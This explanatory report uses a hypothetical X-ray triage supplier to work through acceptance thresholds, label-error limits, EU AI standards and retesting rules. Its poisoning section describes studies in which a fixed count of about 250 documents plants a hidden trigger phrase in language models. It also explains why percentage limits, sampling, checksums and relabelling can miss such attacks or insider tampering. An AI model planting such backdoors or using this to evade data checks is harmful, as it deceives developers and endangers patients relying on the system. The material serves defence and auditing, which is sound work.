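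Different weights would not solve the problem. Each measure in the table counts for 25%. If representativeness counted for 30% and the other three shared the rest equally, the average would fall slightly after the deletion instead of rising. The supplier would have to justify choosing 30% over 25%, since even this small change reverses the result. Multiplying the four results and taking the fourth root penalises low values more heavily, but that score also rises after the deletion, from 62% to 64%.

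The supplier can avoid these problems by setting a minimum for every measure and accepting the file only if it meets them all. With a minimum of 60% for representativeness, the eight remaining scans would fail, however complete and well labelled they were. Label accuracy would need a separate minimum for each type of scanner. An average can still help the supplier choose between files that have passed.

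## Setting integrity criteria for data from different sources

Suppose the X-ray supplier stops using averages and requires only that at least 99% of the labels in each data set be correct. The same rule would then apply to a hospital's archive, a free collection from the internet and a file from a data vendor.

### Two files that are both 99% correct

A file of 100,000 chest X-rays with 1,000 wrong labels just meets a 1% limit on label errors. Suppose 2,000 of the X-rays show a collapsed lung. If the error rate is the same in both groups, 20 collapsed lungs are labeled "clear" and 980 clear scans are labeled "collapsed", so about a third of the 2,960 "collapsed" labels are wrong. If all 1,000 errors are on collapsed lungs, half of the collapsed lungs are labeled "clear".

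| | Errors fall evenly | All errors fall on collapsed lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 99% | 99% |
| "Collapsed" labels that are correct | 67% | 100% |
| Collapsed lungs with the correct label | 99% | 50% |
| Measured sensitivity of a perfect system | 67% | 100% |

The last row shows the result if the supplier tested a system that never makes a mistake on each file. In the first file, the system would rightly clear the 980 mislabelled scans, but the test would count each one as a miss, so the system would fail the hospital's 85% minimum. In the second file, it would find every scan labelled "collapsed", but so would a system that overlooked only the 1,000 mislabelled cases.

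The second file is worse for training. In the first, a scan with an obvious collapse still has a 99% chance of being labeled correctly, so a network can learn what a collapse looks like. In the second, that chance is 50% if the errors are distributed randomly across cases. If the 1,000 cases are instead all small collapses that tired readers overlooked, the network learns to label scans with small collapses as clear.

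The supplier could replace the single 99% limit with two minimums of 97%, one for the share of "collapsed" labels that are correct and one for the share of collapsed lungs that are labelled correctly. Each file would fail one of them. If collapsed and clear scans were mislabelled at the same rate, a file would have to be about 99.94% correct overall to meet the first minimum. The 99% limit is only one percentage point above the accuracy of a file with every scan labelled clear.

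### How much accidental error a model can absorb

One argument for a looser limit is that networks have learned from very bad labels in experiments. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still identified more than 90% of the test digits correctly.

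This is less surprising than it sounds. If the random labels are equally likely to be any of the ten digits, then of 101 labels for pictures of a 7, about 11 say "7" and about 10 say each of the other digits. The right answer keeps a small lead, and a network with enough examples can detect it. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version for errors that are equally likely on every label and equally likely to produce each wrong category. With K categories and unlimited data, certain networks approach the lowest possible error rate as long as

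share of wrong labels < (K − 1) ÷ K

For ten digits, the limit is 90% wrong labels. The experiment with 100 random labels per correct one had about 89%, just under that limit. For two categories, such as "clear" and "collapsed", the limit is 50%.

This proof gives the X-ray supplier little reassurance, because every error in its second file goes in the same direction, which breaks the proof's main condition. The lowest possible error rate also counts a missed collapse and a false alarm equally, which the hospital does not. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks could cope when wrong labels favoured easily confused categories, but needed more data as the share of correct labels fell. A hospital with 2,000 collapsed lungs a year can't easily supply more data.

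Newer models can still learn from data with wrong labels, but with lower accuracy. In *TextTeacher*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, a network trained on ImageNet with half its labels randomly wrong scored 63.2%. The study also describes a training method that uses text about the images, which reached 71.6% with the same share of wrong labels.

Real errors in radiology are seldom random, because doctors and software tend to make mistakes on doubtful cases. *GreenRFM* (2026), which describes a model for radiology scans, treats random errors and errors on doubtful cases separately. In one experiment, the researchers flipped confirmed labels at random. In three others, they changed labels marked "uncertain" to negatives, positives or a random mix of both, and each time they tested the trained model on clean labels.

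The X-ray supplier could use the same design to find its own limit. Suppose its system finds 90% of collapsed lungs on portable scans. If the supplier flips 5% of the training labels at random and retrains, the system finds 88%. If it instead labels all the small collapses as clear and retrains, the system finds 80%. The supplier could then tolerate a few random errors but would need a strict limit on missed small collapses. Because the file already contains some errors, the experiment measures the effect of adding more, not the effect of all the errors in the file.

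Labels in test data need a stricter limit because their errors don't average out. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets, based on suspicious labels that an algorithm picked out and people checked. Correcting the errors did not change the models' ranking, but errors can more easily change whether a system reaches a pass mark. If 3.3% of the "collapsed" labels in the hospital's test were wrong, a system that finds 86% of real cases and correctly clears the mislabelled scans would score about 83% and fail.

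### Why a percentage does not limit poisoning

The errors discussed so far were accidental, whereas someone who poisons a data set chooses which items to alter. An experiment with language models suggests that the number of altered items matters more than their share of the data set.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which poisoned documents were added to models' training text to make them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They normally trained each model on 20 tokens (words or parts of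 words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual amount. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models wrote normally without the phrase, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

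A percentage limit works the other way round, because the number of faulty items it allows grows with the data set:

| Items in the data set | Faulty items that a 1% limit allows | Share made up by 250 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.025% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.00025% |

If 250 items are enough for an attack, the percentage limit rules out an attack only in the smallest of these sets. A stricter limit doesn't help much, because one that allowed only 100 faulty items in 100 million (0.0001%) would not allow even one typing error in a set of 10,000. Adding clean data lowers the percentage of faulty items but doesn't remove the 250.

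A limit of "fewer than 100 poisoned documents" would fit the finding better, but nobody can count such documents by reading a sample. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training text would contain about 155 million documents. An inspector would have to read nearly 1.9 million of them, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of encountering one of the 250 poisoned ones. Reading them at one a minute would take more than 15 years of full-time work, and the inspector would still have to recognise the document as poisoned.

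The study did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and in the first stage of training it tried only two effects, gibberish and a switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, and the team did not test whether either effect survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic says in its account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviour. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, which is a reason to control who can add to a data set.

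Later work supports the main finding but not the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found, in 161 fine-tuning runs, that the result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but poisoning never worked with fewer than 750. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of poisoned data survived later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters and was stronger in the larger ones.

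The share of corrupted data still matters for damage that affects everything a model does. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how a model's general quality on clean text declines as the share of corrupted training text rises, but it does not cover hidden triggers. A percentage limit can therefore be sensible for widespread faults but useless against a small set of deliberately corrupted examples.

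None of these poisoning experiments used X-rays. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical insider who adds about 250 images to a million, causing a hospital network's software to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. In this scenario, nobody finds the cause for years because the errors look like familiar inequalities in health care. The paper also cites studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough to compromise health care systems, so the X-ray supplier should not treat 249 altered scans as safe.

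### Criteria for three sources

Suppose the supplier assembles its 100,000 scans from three sources, and 2% of the scans in each show a collapsed lung. The hospital's archive provides 30,000, labelled by the radiologists who read them at the time. A public collection provides 50,000, with labels that software extracted from written reports. The supplier buys the other 20,000 from a data vendor, whose staff labelled them.

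The archive's likeliest faults are those of hurried people. Software makes the same mistake every time it meets the same wording, so it might label every report that mentions "a previous collapsed lung, now healed" as a current case. The vendor's labels may be excellent, but the supplier has only the vendor's word for how they came about. The following criteria reflect these differences, and all the numbers are invented:

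| Control | Hospital archive | Public set labelled by software | Vendor's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Every scan matches an examination in the hospital's records | Web address, version and download date; original hospital of every scan | Clinic, labeller and date for every scan, with a right to inspect the records |
| Checksum or signature | No file differs from its checksum on the day of export | No file differs from the publisher's checksum | The vendor's digital signature is valid for every delivery |
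| "Collapsed" labels that are correct | At least 97% | At least 90% | At least 97% |
| Collapsed lungs among "clear" labels | At most 0.1% | At most 0.3% | At most 0.1% |
| Limit on one contributor | No radiologist supplies more than 20% of the "collapsed" labels | No unverified uploader supplies more than 100 scans | Nobody can add or change a label without a second person's approval |
| Test of the trained model | Sensitivity on portable scans meets the 85% minimum | Same test, with and without this set | Same test, with and without this set |

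A panel of radiologists checks the labels in random samples against the images, and the supplier accepts a set only if the entire 95% confidence interval is within the limit. For the "collapsed" labels, the panel could reread 208 scans from each source. The archive and the vendor's set would pass with at most two wrong labels, and the public set with at most 13. The panel must look at the images because rereading the written reports could repeat the software's mistakes.

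The "clear" labels take far more work to check. An error rate of 0.1% would mean that 29 of the archive's 29,400 scans labeled clear show a collapsed lung, about 5% of all the archive's collapsed-lung cases. To support a limit of 0.1%, the panel would have to reread about 3,000 of those scans without finding an error. For the public set's limit of 0.3%, about 1,000 would be enough.

An algorithm that flags suspicious labels, like the one behind the 3.3% figure, would find more errors per hour of reading. But it gives only a minimum error count, since it may miss some. The supplier could use it to correct the file, then draw a fresh random sample to show how many errors may remain.

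The public set has looser label limits because, in this example, the supplier uses it only for the first stage of training and finishes with the other two sets. Training on those sets may correct some of what the network learned from wrong labels. This doesn't justify looser checks on who could alter the files, because Hu and colleagues found poisoning effects that survived later training on clean data.

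The response to a failure should also differ between the controls. If the panel finds five wrong "collapsed" labels in the archive sample, radiologists can relabel the rest and the supplier can test again. A single file that does not match its checksum should stop the training, as it would for the apple sorter, even if the file's label is correct.

### What each control misses

A checksum shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the checksum, so it can't reveal labels that a vendor's employee altered earlier. It also can't reveal that an intruder has replaced both a public dataset and the checksum posted on the same website, so the supplier should get the checksum through another channel. The supplier also needs new checksums after every legitimate change, because even resizing the images changes every file's checksum.

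A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, since only someone with the vendor's secret key can produce it. It doesn't show whether the labels are right, because a dishonest vendor or someone who stole the key can also sign a poisoned file.

Provenance records can be false, and even an accurate record can describe bad data. The insider in the health care scenario adds images as part of the job, so the record would look normal. Provenance is more useful once someone has discovered a problem. If the publisher announces that one uploader's scans were fakes, a supplier with good records can find and remove them, then retrain the model. Without those records, the supplier might have to discard all 50,000 images.

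Relabelling catches wrong labels but not altered images with correct labels. An attack can also look like ordinary carelessness. If someone planted 50 of the 1,000 "collapsed" labels in the public set, the panel would expect to find about ten of them among its 208 scans, and the set would still pass because its limit is 13. The panel should therefore check whether the errors have anything in common, such as an uploader or a date, even when the number of errors is within the limit.

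Limits on contributors work only if the supplier knows who they are. One person with five accounts could upload 500 scans to the public set. In the archive, the 20% limit keeps one radiologist's habits from dominating the labels, but it still allows that radiologist to supply 120 "collapsed" labels and thousands of "clear" ones, so it offers little protection against a deliberate attack. A rule that no company may supply more than a fifth of the data would allow all 20,000 of the vendor's scans.

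Tests of the trained model can miss small effects as well as hidden ones. If sensitivity on 200 portable scans falls from 90% to 88% when the supplier adds the vendor's set, the difference is four cases and may be chance. A larger test would show whether the drop was real, but not whether the system fails on a marking that appears in none of the test scans. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned behaved normally until the trigger phrase appeared, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase can only guess at it.

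These weaknesses only partly overlap. Relabelling may reveal the altered labels that the vendor's checksum missed, and provenance records may then link them to one employee. An employee who alters images but leaves the labels correct could still get past every control in the table, so the vendor's set also needs a second person to approve changes to the images.

### What the security standards require

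The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers much of this list but sets no numerical limit on data errors. It requires developers to keep an audit trail for data sets and to document where public training data came from, how they obtained them and how the model uses them. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time. ETSI explains that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and can then use these records to check whether a reported attack affected their data.

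The standard also requires checks on data when developers design a model, and again when they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning. Developers must protect training data against unauthorised access. They must also assess any outside provider before working with it, and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. The X-ray supplier would therefore have to assess the data vendor before buying the 20,000 scans. But the standard sets no minimum number of labels to recheck and no limit on how many may be wrong, so a supplier could recheck the labels on ten scans and claim to have checked the data.

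The standard explicitly requires cryptographic hashes, which serve as secure checksums, for parts of a model that a developer makes available to others. It also requires developers to have ways to track, authenticate and secure their assets, which could include training files, but doesn't prescribe a method. A hospital can use a finished model's hash to check that it has the file the supplier released, but not to check whether the training data were sound.

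ETSI requires security testing before release and further tests by the organisation that puts the system into use. It recommends using independent testers and analysing records of the system's operation for signs of poisoning. The hospital would therefore have to run its own tests and could not rely entirely on the supplier's.

CEN/CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which includes resilience to data poisoning. It covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, and has clauses on testing resistance to poisoning and on acceptance criteria. According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. CEN/CENELEC acknowledge that no set of measures can remove every risk. Where a technique is not reasonably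 attainable, they let a provider use alternatives if it justifies them in its technical documentation.

The draft of prEN 18282 may still change. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German notice of the draft, gives 15 July 2026 as the deadline for public comments. A contract that cites the draft should therefore specify the edition and include in full the acceptance criteria it relies on.

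The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than usual, because it includes tampering with data that a finished system looks up while in use. A hospital chatbot that searches a collection of treatment guidelines would therefore need integrity criteria for that collection too. However, the draft's stated aim of resilience against "unauthorized third parties" may be too narrow for the hospital, because a vendor's employee whose job is to edit labels is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. The hospital can close this gap with a contract that covers harmful changes by anyone, including people with permission to edit the data.

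## How outsiders judge the criteria, and when to revise them

Suppose an auditor reads in the X-ray supplier's file that the system must find at least 80% of collapsed lungs on portable scans, and that it found 84% in the final test. The supplier chose the 80% threshold itself, so the auditor has to judge the threshold as well as the result.

### Six questions for the developer

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
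|---|---|---|
| Did the supplier fix the threshold before testing? | A test plan that the hospital received before the first run | A threshold that first appears in the test report |
| Which harm justifies it? | A calculation that starts from the current readers' misses | "80% is usual for this kind of product" |
| Whom did the supplier consult? | Named radiologists and a patients' group, with their objections and the replies | "We consulted stakeholders" |
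| Do the test conditions match use? | Scans from the hospital's scanner models, run on the hardware it will use | Clear images from a public collection, run on a laboratory computer |
| Does the report show weak subgroups? | Results, case numbers and confidence bounds for each scanner type and patient group | One average for all patients |
| What happens after a failure? | Portable scans go back to human readers the same day, and a named person decides what follows | "We will retrain the model and test it again" |

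The auditor should first ask whether the supplier set the threshold before the test, because a supplier that picked 80% after seeing the model score 84% can usually find a harm calculation that gives 80%. Anyone can change the date on a file, so the supplier should send the hospital the plan, or at least its checksum, before the test. The auditor should also ask for the results of earlier trial runs, which may show that the supplier set the threshold to suit the model.

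To check the harm calculation, the auditor can ask the supplier what the threshold would be if the current readers missed 10% of portable cases instead of 15%. A supplier that derived its threshold from the readers' record would have to raise it by five points. If the supplier still answers 80%, it probably didn't use the calculation to choose the threshold.

To check the consultation, the auditor can phone one of the people named and ask whether they saw the number, since a radiologist who agreed only that high sensitivity is important has not approved a threshold of 80%.

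Outsiders can best check the test conditions by repeating the test. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest that standards could require providers to supply a packaged test environment so that outsiders can rerun a test easily. Because two runs of the same model may differ slightly, Bisconti and Galisai define reproducibility as stable measured properties rather than identical outputs. An auditor would need to know in advance how much variation to expect.

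Subgroup results can look reassuring only because the groups are small. If the system found 11 of 12 collapsed lungs in patients under 18, the report could accurately give a sensitivity of 92%. But the one-sided 95% lower bound is only about 66%, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system works for these patients. Honest developers would say so in the report and either exclude children from the intended use or collect more cases.

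The auditor should check that the plan for failures would work in practice by asking who would take over if the system were switched off at three in the morning. If the hospital has moved the readers who used to sort the scans to other duties, nobody would be left to find the urgent ones.

A supplier can answer all six questions well and still tolerate more harm than an authority would. The auditor can report the disagreement, but can insist on a stricter number only if a contract, standard or law sets a limit.

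### What European law provides so far

The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the request to May 2023 and its amendment to January 2025. The request lists accuracy and robustness separately, as items 6 and 7, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*. The Commission describes both as "specifications" for AI systems, and its list gives no values.

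The standards bodies first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in Part 2 of prEN 18229, a series on trustworthy AI, but later reassigned that part to transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 15 May 2025 as the start of the original Part 2 project. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg dated July 2026, includes parts on logging, transparency and human oversight but none on accuracy or robustness. DIN gives 4 August as the start date for both Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. Neither project's notice listed a draft that month.

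The rest of the series is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Part 1, on logging, went out for comment in May, and DIN says the German comment period for Part 3, on human oversight, ended on 7 October. A buyer looking for the robustness standard could also order the wrong document, because DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, although the abstract describes a standard on transparency.

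Part 4 is unlikely to contain a limit for X-ray software, because StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its requirements and guidance on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector".

The EU has so far cited one harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). A provider who follows the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires a quality management system (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). Robustness falls under Article 15, so conformity with EN 18286 does not show an auditor that a robustness threshold is adequate.

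The duties will apply later than planned. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, set new dates. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and border control apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI safety components in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The X-ray system would probably fall under the second date, because medical devices stay within the full high-risk rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* explains that lawmakers postponed the dates because the standards were not finished and several countries had not yet appointed the authorities and assessment bodies.

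EN 18286 took just under a year to go from the start of public comment, on 30 October 2025, to the announcement of its citation. At that pace, a draft on robustness would have to go out for comment by mid-December 2026 to be ready for the first date, and by mid-August 2027 for the second. A project that began only in August is unlikely to meet the December deadline. If the standard is late, providers will still have to meet Article 15, but will have to show in their own way that their level of robustness is "appropriate".

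Systems in service before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. So a hospital that buys the X-ray system in 2027 could use it for years without the Act's robustness requirement applying. The exemption also gives the supplier a reason to delay a redesign that patients may need.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. If the public comment stage goes well, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies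 develop these standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The auditor's question about consultation also applies to a standards committee, especially if its standard determines which thresholds count as justified.

National guidance can help in the meantime, although it does not give a presumption of conformity. AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, covers accuracy in its Guide 9 and robustness in Guide 10, which the legal news site Mondaq summarises. Guide 9 bases the choice of an accuracy metric on the system's purpose and the risks the provider has identified. It recommends keeping all metrics in one central place and giving a measure of uncertainty with each output. It also warns developers not to use test data to adjust a model's settings.

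Under Guide 10, the provider follows much the same steps as in Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, so the provider both sets the target and decides whether the system has met it. The guide is more specific about the test equipment, which should match the memory and processing speed of the system in use. It also suggests a function that shuts the system down automatically if the people responsible do not respond to an alert in time.

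### Who should fix the numbers

Bisconti and Galisai want horizontal standards, which cover all AI systems, to prescribe the process, and they want sector standards, which they call profiles, to set the thresholds. They argue that an AI system is usually one component of a larger system. For example, a program that predicts machine failures does little direct harm. The risk depends on whether operators trust its warnings and how they change the maintenance schedule, which a committee writing rules for all AI systems cannot know.

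In their scheme, a general standard could define a family of tests for unfamiliar inputs. A clinical profile could then require a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a given range of disease frequencies, and a rail profile could use the same tests with different limits. Laboratories could keep the same tools and skills across profiles. Tamponi and colleagues propose similar layered standards but leave open where the thresholds belong, whereas this scheme puts them in the profiles.

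At least one of the two researchers, Bisconti, knows the process from inside, since StandICT.eu lists him as a chair in connection with Part 2 of prEN 18229. However, they only sketch the clinical and rail profiles, and they acknowledge that with two layers, the medical and digital authorities might each assume the other has checked a requirement. Where nobody yet knows a suitable threshold, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm. The hospital could start with one ward and have its readers continue to sort the same scans.

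Until a sector has its profile, the provider sets the limit, which has some advantages. The provider knows how its model fails and can set a limit for a new use in weeks, whereas a committee may need years. A public limit can also be wrong for some settings. Suppose an authority required every system to find 85% of collapsed lungs on portable scans. In a small hospital with no radiologist at night, the current staff might find 70%. A system that found 80% would help these patients, but the rule would prohibit it.

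One argument for public limits is that the supplier pays for a stricter threshold, through more training scans and delayed releases, while the benefit goes to patients who did not choose the supplier and may never learn that its system missed their condition. Even a conscientious supplier has to answer to its investors. An authority does not bear these costs, and it can collect results from many hospitals, including those where the system did badly.

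The authority could reasonably decide how much harm is tolerable and let the provider work out how to test for it. Rather than set one percentage, it could require a system that replaces human readers to find at least as many cases as those readers do in each important group of patients. Each hospital would then measure its own readers, and the minimum would be 85% in the first hospital and 70% in the small one. The drawbacks are that this rule accepts poor care wherever care is already poor, and that measuring the readers takes time. Once the authority had gathered enough results, it could add a national minimum.

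Fixed public numbers make more sense where cases are alike, as with fingerprint readers. An entirely new task may have no human record to compare with, and the provider will have to propose the first number. Someone who does not profit from the sale should then approve it for a limited period, so that it does not become permanent by default.

### What NIST's proof shows about passing once

Suppliers would prefer to pass a test only once, whoever sets the threshold. On 9 June 2026, NIST presented a mathematical proof as an argument against this approach to AI security. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) concludes that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters meant to block forbidden requests, can withstand every adversarial prompt, a text written to get past them.

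Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, adapts the incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev imagines a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. He then considers statements of this form:

"Every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits."

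Anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. But only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Now let n be one million. A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. Writing one million takes only 20 bits, so the program can be much shorter than a million bits. If it ever printed a prompt, a short program would have output something that only long programs can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is often true.

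The first version of the theorem assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. The second limits prompt length, as real systems do, and assumes far fewer guardrails than possible adversarial prompts. Both versions treat the checker's work as a computation.

The theorem does not fully support NIST's conclusion. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of a program, which a filter does not need to determine to block a prompt. Vassilev infers directly from the theorem that some prompts will evade any policy, but this step needs a separate argument. A filter that refused every prompt would stop all attacks, so the claim can hold only for systems that must also answer legitimate requests. And if prompts have a maximum length, a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, although nobody could write it down.

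NIST's practical advice has better support from experience. The rankings of image classifiers show that a new attack can lower a model's measured robustness even if the model hasn't changed. NIST recommends that testers constantly look for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers can spend. A buyer could turn this into a criterion, such as no successful attack in 400 hours of work by independent testers each quarter, and raise the number of hours as attackers get better tools.

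The X-ray system takes no written prompts, so the proof has little bearing on it. The reasons to test it again are that the hospital's scanners, its patients and the model itself can change.

### When to test again and when to change the threshold

Repeating every test after every small change would be too expensive. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to separate what a provider can monitor continuously, what it should test at intervals, and which changes call for a formal reassessment. The provider should write down the rule for this before the first change occurs. For the X-ray system, the rule could look like this:

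| Trigger | Test again? | Reconsider the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| New portable scanners | Yes | Yes, because human readers may also do better with the new images |
| Retraining on new scans | Yes | Only if the intended use changes |
| Drift, a gradual change in scans or patients | Yes, once monitoring shows it | If the number or mix of cases has changed |
| A serious incident | Yes, on similar cases | If a miss does more harm than the hospital assumed |

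Repeating the original test may not be enough after the hospital gets new scanners. Suppose clearer images raise the system's sensitivity on portable scans from 86% to 88%, but human readers now find 92% of the cases. The system would still pass the test because it meets the 85% minimum, yet patients would be better off without it. The hospital based the minimum on its readers' performance, so it should raise the minimum to 92%. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires regular tests against the same thresholds during operation, and such tests cannot show that a threshold is out of date.

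The hospital would notice this only if it kept measuring how well its readers sort scans. Once the system sorts the scans, the readers no longer do, and their skill may fade. The hospital could have them sort a random sample each year without seeing the system's flags.

A threshold can also become too strict by accident. Suppose the hospital takes over a neighbouring one, and the number of collapsed lungs it sees rises from 2,000 to 3,000 a year. If its readers still miss 10% of them, they will miss 300 a year instead of 200. But if the contract still allows the system only 200 misses a year, the system may miss only 6.7%. The hospital may want this improvement, but it should decide on it openly, not get it by default from an old contract.

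A rule for monitoring drift needs to allow for chance. A radiologist eventually reads every scan, so the hospital will learn of most misses. With 200 portable cases a year, it sees about 17 a month. Suppose it investigates whenever the system misses five or more in a month. A system with a steady sensitivity of 90% would trigger an investigation in about 2% of months, which gives a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If its sensitivity fell to 75%, the rule would have a 43% chance of detecting the fall in any one month and an 81% chance within three months. A lower threshold would catch the fall sooner but cause more false alarms.

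A death after a missed scan calls for a check of the hospital's assumptions, but a single death does not prove that the system has breached its criterion, because the hospital accepted up to 200 misses a year. If the investigation finds that unflagged scans wait six hours at night instead of the assumed two, each miss is more dangerous than the hospital thought. The hospital should then tolerate fewer misses or shorten the wait, even if the system performs as the supplier promised.

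Allowing thresholds to be revised also lets a supplier loosen one after failing a test. The contract should allow a change only for new information about the harm, the number of cases or the human readers, and never because of the system's score. Someone other than the supplier should approve the change. The next report should give the result against both the old and new thresholds, so that an auditor can see whether the system improved or the threshold changed.
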